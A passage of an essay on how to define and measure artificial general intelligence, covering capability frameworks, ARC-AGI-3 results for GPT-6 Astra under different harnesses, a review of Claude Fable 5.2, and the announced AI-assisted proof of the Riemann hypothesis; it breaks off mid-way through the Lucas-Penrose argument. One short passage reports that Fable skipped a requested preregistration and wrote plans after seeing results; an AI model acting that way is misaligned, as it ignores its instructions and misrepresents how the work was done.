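1. **Test the system.** Each faculty needs several tasks that vary in format and difficulty. The developers of the system should not have access to the questions, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. **Test people.** A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.
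3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, researchers work out what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms.

The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that there are still no good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also say that many existing tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers.

They describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as able to match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but the people it outscores may differ from one faculty to the next. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median in all of them, so a system exactly at the median in each would outscore only that one person in every faculty. If the scores rose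 and fell together perfectly, it would outscore half the sample in every faculty. The true figure is somewhere in between, since people who are good at one mental test tend to be good at others.

The same difficulty is much smaller at the 99th percentile. At most 1% of people could beat the system in each faculty, so at most 10% could beat it in one or more of the ten. However the faculties are related, Burnell and colleagues are therefore close to right when they describe such a system as a match for almost anyone in the sample.

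They also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, not just the model. They admit that the same model will then appear more intelligent with a better harness (the software around it), much as a person might with a calculator. Some tools defeat the purpose of a test. For example, a test of historical knowledge measures searching rather than memory if the system can search the internet.

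This affects how one would score a model that saves notes after each conversation and reads them before the next, so that it can recall what someone told it yesterday. Burnell and colleagues judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism, so they would presumably give the model credit. Hendrycks and colleagues might not. They call heavy reliance on long inputs and document searches "capability contortions", meaning workarounds that hide a missing ability, and they think long inputs fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. An employee's feel for a particular client, for example, is hard to write down. Testing what the system can still do after several weeks would be the best way to find out whether its notes are good enough.

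### Whether human categories fit machines

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on human intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues do use that research, but the categories they borrow come from correlations among people's test scores, and the correlations may be different in machines.

In reading and writing, for example, GPT-4 got full marks for writing and none for recognising letters and decoding words. Almost anyone who can write a clear essay can also say which letter is missing from a word. GPT-4 had difficulty with this because language models receive text in pieces that are often longer than a letter. The two skills belong in one category for people because people learn to write by way of letters, which GPT-4 did not do.

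The categories matter because no test covers everything. People who are good at repeating lists of digits or solving the puzzles in an IQ test tend to be good at other things too, but a machine may not be. Morris and colleagues similarly warned that researchers should check whether a human test is suitable for machines before using it. The theory is open to dispute even for people, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to a 2019 article by the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom on the challenges to it.

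The list can still serve as a checklist. To find out whether a machine can do what people do, researchers can test each narrow ability directly, whether or not the abilities are related in machines as they are in people. But they cannot assume that a machine has the abilities they did not test. A checklist of human abilities will also miss things that only machines can do. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving the world by laser and generating images directly, and they expect to revise their list as systems develop other abilities that people lack.

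### Weights and physical skill

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain the same weight to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. With equal weights, an ability counts for more if it is split into more domains. Memory has three of the ten domains and reasoning has one, so memory counts three times as much. If the three memory domains had double weight, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 50. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics had double weight instead, the total would rise to 66.

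*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the definition is less stable than the psychological theory behind it. The theory fixes the broad structure, but whoever applies the definition still has to choose the weights and the method of averaging, and decide how to adapt human tests and treat memory. The definition also doesn't specify whether a system may rely on someone else to prompt it.

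Physical skill is an example of how much the choice of abilities can matter. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Morris and colleagues thought that physical skill makes a system more general but that AGI does not require it. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot under "generation", but leave touch and smell for a later version. The scoring schemes in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) go further. Both start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but include a sensory and motor domain. The second paper justifies its categories by the central role of the body in human thought.

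If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept all 16 of McGrew's broad abilities, and GPT-5 had scored 0 in the six extra ones, its average would have been 36 instead of 57. The model would be just as capable, but it would look much further from the human level. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives making a sandwich as an example of what frontier models cannot do, and many people would see that as a reason to say that machines have not caught up with us.

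Leaving out physical skill is reasonable if the claim is only about intellectual work, which Hawking's case showed a person can do with very little movement. But physical and intellectual skills overlap. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' speed tests involves drawing circles with a mouse, and one of their visual tests involves working out which way to pull a suitcase zip. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen takes planning, attention and knowledge of what will burn, as well as manual skill. If a system got full marks on a list without physical skills, it would be misleading to call it human-level without adding that it had matched people at the listed abilities.

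### Which humans set the standard

The three proposals compare machines with different people. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a machine's written English only with that of adults literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues use a broad sample of adults who finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind a single well-educated adult.

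Suppose only 1% of adults can read Finnish, and a model translates from it better than 40% of them. The model is at the 40th percentile of skilled adults, so it falls short of Competent. Among all adults, the same translations put it at the 99.4th percentile, because it outperforms the 99% who can't read Finnish and two-fifths of the remaining 1%. The difference would usually be smaller on the basic abilities that Burnell and colleagues want to test, since almost everyone has some skill at remembering or paying attention.

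The well-educated adult is also a higher standard than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which takes more than a degree. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or cannot keep a beat. The paper gives no scores for a sample of ordinary people, and Burnell and colleagues complain that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. If typical graduates scored 80, GPT-5's score of 57 would be 23 points below theirs, although it is 43 points below 100.

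A standard made up of skilled adults may be higher still. A good lawyer may know no organic chemistry, write no code and speak only one language. If the list of tasks included enough specialised skills, she and everyone else would fall below the median skilled adult on most of them, so no living person would be as general as a Competent AGI. A ten-year-old would fall below all three standards, although ten-year-olds can learn new games, make plans and talk about almost anything. It would be strange to deny that a machine with the same profile had general intelligence.

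## GPT-6 Astra: learning in unfamiliar environments and the claim that AGI has arrived

Some researchers think a child's ability to pick up a new game is a better sign of intelligence than any list of adult skills. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need, and prominent figures in the industry said AGI had arrived.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

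Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that even great skill at a task tells us little about a machine's intelligence. A person who plays chess well must be intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess, and they learned it with an ability that they could also have used for other things. But developers can make a program skilled by building in knowledge of the game or giving it unlimited practice, and skill produced this way mostly reflects the developers' intelligence.

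Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure allows for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed, and how far it had to generalise from that experience. In a very simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two systems master the same new game, with a difficulty of 12 units, and both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. The first needs 3 units of practice, so it scores 12 ÷ (1 + 3) = 3. The second needs 11, so it scores 12 ÷ (1 + 11) = 1. They now play equally well, but the first is three times as intelligent by this measure. Chollet's full version measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

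He also distinguished degrees of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility does not generalise at all. One that learns to tell cats from dogs in new photographs generalises within a single task. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would generalise broadly. Humans go further, since they can handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before.

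On this view, a machine shows breadth by learning. A machine with a thousand separate skills may fail at the next task, but one that learns efficiently can keep adding skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) concludes from this that being more intelligent means being more generally intelligent, so generality is a matter of degree. Chollet limited the range of tasks to those within human experience, because he thought an absolute scale like Legg and Hutter's was unattainable. He would also leave reading and writing out of a test, since people acquire these skills through experience, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues gave them ten points out of a hundred.

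*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning manifests intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more. Henry Molaison could still reason after losing almost all ability to learn new facts, which supports that doubt. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to build tests, and he did not claim that his was the one true definition.

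### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released its latest test in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. In one game, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

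A player has to explore, work out how the game works, find the goal, and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little help. They require only knowledge that people have from an early age, such as that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, and it made them harder and different from the public ones so that developers could not prepare a model by studying those. It tested the leading models on a semi-private set of 55.

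Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. For each level:

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

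Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human count gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An AI that matches the human count on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score only 10%. A total of 60% can therefore come from solving many games inefficiently or fewer games well.

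### The scores in 2026

| Date | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure was later revised. When the test came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then compared models with the second-best of the ten people who tried each game. By April it had switched to the median, which put Opus 4.6 in the lead.

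Astra's 62.7% is the figure to compare with the earlier ones. News outlets, including TNW, have often compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November, but Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists no ARC-AGI-3 result for it.

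ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording, for example, the lengths of movable parts and the coordinates of the button that controlled each one. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even when they solved a game.

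The human baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in how its own models compare, but the private games are harder for people too, so the average person would probably not score much higher on them. Astra may therefore have outscored the average person even on the Standard harness, though it fell well short of the people who finished each level.

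### What the two harnesses change

Both harnesses present the same games and accept the same moves, but they differ in what is still available to the model when it chooses its next move.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model must select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's own developer built for managing long conversations. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the conversation when it becomes too long.

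OpenAI had argued for these features in July. It found that the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time from its past moves and brief notes. The oldest moves also dropped out of view as the game went on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

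The effect on Astra was larger:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. It scored 96.7% with the reasoning setting at "none". At that setting it presumably had little or no private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from having a better record of the game. On the Standard harness, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it then did more of its working in the visible notes, which carried over.

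Some harnesses deserve less credit than others. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games, which is a case of buying skill in Chollet's sense.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but accepts general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the test. This distinction is sensible, because a feature that helps a model remember any long conversation doesn't give it knowledge of how to get past a guard.

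TNW concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in ChatGPT and its coding product, so many customers get the assembled system too. The claim that Astra matches people at these games is fair if it refers to the whole system, including that memory. We do not test people by erasing their train of thought after every move. The 62.7% score is a narrower but still useful measure of how well the model copes when it has to choose what to write down.

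A harness can also hide differences between models. The developers of Strands Agents, a kit for building AI agents, say that their harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. They are describing their own product, but if the claim is right, a score near 100% doesn't show that Astra is the better learner. ARC Prize labels the results on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* by harness so that readers can compare models that used the same one.

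### Experience and cost that the score does not count

Chollet's definition divides by prior knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game, not what a model learned in training. The foundation suspects that companies' models had learned its two earlier tests this way. Google's Gemini 3 used those tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the foundation's prompt had not mentioned it.

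A similar doubt applies to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Opus 5's results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of this type, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on.

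Astra came out later still, so the same question applies to it. If it had practised on similar games, it would have generalised less far than its action count suggests. Its performance would still have some value, and many of the human testers had presumably played video games for years. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI before companies did, makes a broader complaint. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes him as saying that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

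Thinking time also doesn't affect the score. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. It estimates that the brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. These costs are irrelevant to whether a system can learn from little experience, but they matter if efficiency includes everything a learner uses.

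The scores may understate the models' abilities, because people see the games as pictures while the models receive each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. *ARC-AGI-3* had concluded that perception was not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games once it had the right strategy, but perception could still be the limiting factor in other games. If perception is the main difficulty, a low score may partly reflect how hard it is to see a moving object in a table of numbers.

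### The claim that AGI has arrived

At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might later look back on this as the time when AGI was created. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man said which definition or test he had in mind.

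OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. The definition also leaves out a good deal of care and moral judgement. The evidence that Astra meets even this definition is thin. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for Astra, including 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, but a percentage of tasks completed does not show whether the system outperforms the people who do that work.

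ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures one part of intelligence. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

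Walsh's prediction may well be right, but a few strange failures don't rule out general intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued. Such failures would matter more if they were common or showed that Astra lacked a whole kind of ability.

The AGI Society assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to measures of the length of task a system can complete. It found that none was generally accepted, and for the imitation game it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. A company's models may be able to do a great many things between them even if no single model can do them all. Days after the launch, for example, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra had only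 helped to formalise and check it.

Gary Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set earlier. They had agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing long programs without errors, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Another task, learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours, is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

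Marcus is right that a few games cannot substitute for such a varied list. But three of his tasks require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Nearly everyone would fail all three and score at most seven out of ten. A machine might therefore fall short of eight and still be as general as most people, though one that reached eight would have a strong claim to general intelligence.

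Others think AGI arrived years before Astra. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. He thinks the first large language models were already AGI because they were general, although they were not very good at anything. On this view, Astra is a more capable general system rather than the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

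AGI has also been a contractual term for OpenAI. Microsoft's early agreements with the company gave it rights to OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had been reached. In 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so Brockman's personal opinion would have had no effect. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, but Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

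### Claude Fable 5.2 as uneven AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, reviewed Claude Fable 5.2 on his blog, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. By that standard, he called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it was still much worse than people at parts of many tasks.

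Mollick had used the model before its release and gave it tasks from several fields. The model turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, although he knew of no public instructions for doing so. It read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked first time. It also planned a business that would tell equipment suppliers about forthcoming park and water projects, using public records from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his students had produced the plan, but he did not go on to test whether Fable could run the business.

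The weaknesses he found were mostly in judgement. When he asked for an enjoyable version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable first made an accurate but joyless website, then a childish game with bells to ring. It corrected such faults in minutes, but only after he pointed them out.

Fable also wrote a research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Mollick thought the design was clever and the paper close to a real contribution, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything. He had asked Fable to preregister its methods, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

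These are one person's impressions, and nobody had fully checked the research. Still, his examples are more varied than a set of puzzles, and they help show where the model's abilities were uneven. It had enough knowledge and technical skill for each project but couldn't reliably tell when the work was good or finished, an ability Burnell and colleagues would class under metacognition.

### Whether machine abilities are still separate

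An older objection to machine intelligence is that a machine's abilities do not make a mind because they are episodic, detached from the physical world, and not integrated with each other. An ability is episodic if the machine retains nothing from using it once the task ends. The calculator and text editor on Rapaport's laptop, for example, are not integrated.

The complaint about integration has become much harder to defend. To make the keyboard games, Fable had to combine reading code, working out how a device behaves and designing something fun. In a version of the maze game where Astra could write and run its own programs, it first wrote one to find its way, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models are more integrated than people in one respect. Brain damage can destroy a person's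 language without affecting their ability to play chess or do mathematics, but he sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in the models.

The evidence on long tasks is more mixed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Anthropic's account of how Fable 5.2 built a working prototype of an operating system. Starting from an empty folder, it coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, or separate copies working on parts of the job, for eight days. The task was very long and its parts had to fit together, but the result doesn't show that a single mind did the work, since a company of a thousand employees can also build an operating system without being one thinker. Mollick's 182-page paper also shows that a model can work for a long time without keeping the whole in proportion.

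Working through a long task is also different from having lasting memory. Astra carried what it learned from one level of a game to the next, but the harness stored much of that information. Playing a game did not change the model's parameters, so it would begin the next game with no more skill than before unless software passed on its notes. If we count the software as part of the system, this is an improvement on GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories, but it still differs from how a child gets better at games in general by playing them.

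The older objection is still strongest for physical skill, though weaker than it was a year earlier. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, robots controlled by Fable solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. The company says Fable can do robotics tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable scored 64.9%, better than most systems built specifically to control robots.

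Astra scored only 29.8% on the same test. Its efficiency at learning grid games evidently did not carry over to controlling a pair of arms, which is a reason to doubt that ARC-AGI-3 measures learning in general. The games also don't test acting under time pressure. Nothing on the grid changes until the player moves, so Astra can take as long as it needs to choose a move, but a robot in a kitchen has to act while the milk on the stove keeps heating up.

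## The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis: what surpassing the human level would mean

Astra's scores came from games that people can already play. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had managed to prove it in 167 years. Two days later, the entrepreneur Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived.

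In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, are complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely connected with the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the primes thin out very regularly. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million, which is about 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error cannot exceed about 550, and that the limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

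Alpöge posted a four-page note rather than a conventional paper, along with about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The code also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions. Many news reports repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said he had been joking and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

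### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function with a repeated zero at every point he wanted to count. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, which limits the number of points. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with a tenfold zero at each point allows at most 100 points. But constructing repeated zeros relies on calculus, and it is hard to see how to differentiate a whole number.

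*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge had seen two very different ideas work together in a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to a comparable situation in the real one. In place of repeated zeros, they used a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum of length one million would need 1,000. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked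 out.

An earlier attempt with much less human guidance failed. In August 2026, Anthropic described asking a research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude directed 60 copies of itself and tried 650 ideas that did not work, while the staff did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American. It did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros are where Riemann expected, up from 41.6%. Even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and the exceptions could be so rare that they make up 0% of them. At the time, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no way for such approaches to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

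The November proof benefited from Alpöge's ideas, a related result that OpenAI had published on 6 October, and perhaps a stronger model. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or how much computing power he used. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

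### How far mathematicians have checked the proof

A computer can confirm that a Lean proof is valid, but people also have to make sure that it proves the right thing. A joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reported four checks:

1. The Lean version of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had already vetted it.
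2. The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same output.
3. The final theorem is the same as Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step follows. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several programs matters because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, which covered the generalised hypothesis, and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, released a version of only about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found no errors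 in that either. The claim therefore has far more support than an ordinary announcement, and it is reasonable to regard the hypothesis as proved.

Mathematicians understand much less of the proof than they have verified. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements but does not fully prove any of them. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note written with help from ChatGPT. As MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains, she showed that the hypothesis is true if a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a given limit. A zero in the wrong place would eventually push the sum above that limit. But she left the hardest part, showing that the sum stays below the limit, to the Lean proof.

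There are also written versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did much of the work on them and that no independent reviewer had checked them in full by the start of December. The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules come from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

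In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. They included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that the zeta function has no zeros whose real part is above some fixed number less than 1. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reported in November that confirming the October solutions could take some time, so the number of confirmed theorems may be lower than 722. OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow has not won as much confidence as Alpöge's proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

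### Whether superintelligence has arrived

In his post on 22 November, Musk welcomed people to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines far surpass humans and technology begins to advance much faster. El Cronista (2026) notes that he did not name the model he meant or present specific evidence. LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots could not come close to what an eight-year-old can do, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Among the answers to LeCun that NDTV (2026) quotes, one person pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

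Both answers have some force against LeCun's example, but Musk's claim has a more basic problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. One proof shows great depth in only one domain, even if that domain is very hard.

If physical tasks are excluded on the ground that Bostrom meant intellectual performance, LeCun's examples no longer apply, but Musk would still need evidence from many other fields, such as law, history, business and dealing with people. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders could not test its breadth. The released model, Fable 5.2, could not reliably judge whether its own work was good or finished, a problem that an intellect greatly exceeding ours in almost every domain would not have.

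Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take:

| Form | Bostrom's description | Evidence from the work on the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does everything a human mind can do, but much faster | The proof took about six weeks, though it drew on generations of human mathematics |
| Collective | Many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields | Claude coordinated 60 copies of itself in August, but on one problem |
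| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter | Claude may have had ideas beyond any mathematician's, but in one field |

A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in under an hour. Higher speed is different from higher quality, because some tasks may be beyond a mind however long it has. A dog with a million years to think would presumably still not discover calculus. Bostrom thought a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the others.

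It is too early to say whether Claude showed superior quality even in mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Maynard says nobody yet knows how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques. At first glance, his Oxford colleague Jonathan Keating thinks the proof's ingredients are completely different from those of the quasi-Riemann proof, in which researchers recognised many familiar ideas.

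Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably their most difficult mental work. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng doesn't think it was mathematics at all. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling that mountaineering. She is right that mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, but a proof can't skip the climb as a helicopter does, because it has to include every step from the axioms to the theorem. Claude, with Alpöge's help, went further in finding those steps than anyone had before.

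### The objection from Gödel's theorem

If machines have to surpass people in virtually all domains, a limit on their mathematics would be a serious obstacle. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that there is one, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books of 1989 and 1994. It goes like this:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the mathematical truths that a person can. Everything it proves follows from a fixed set of axioms and rules, which make up a formal system, F.
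2. If F includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence about numbers, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
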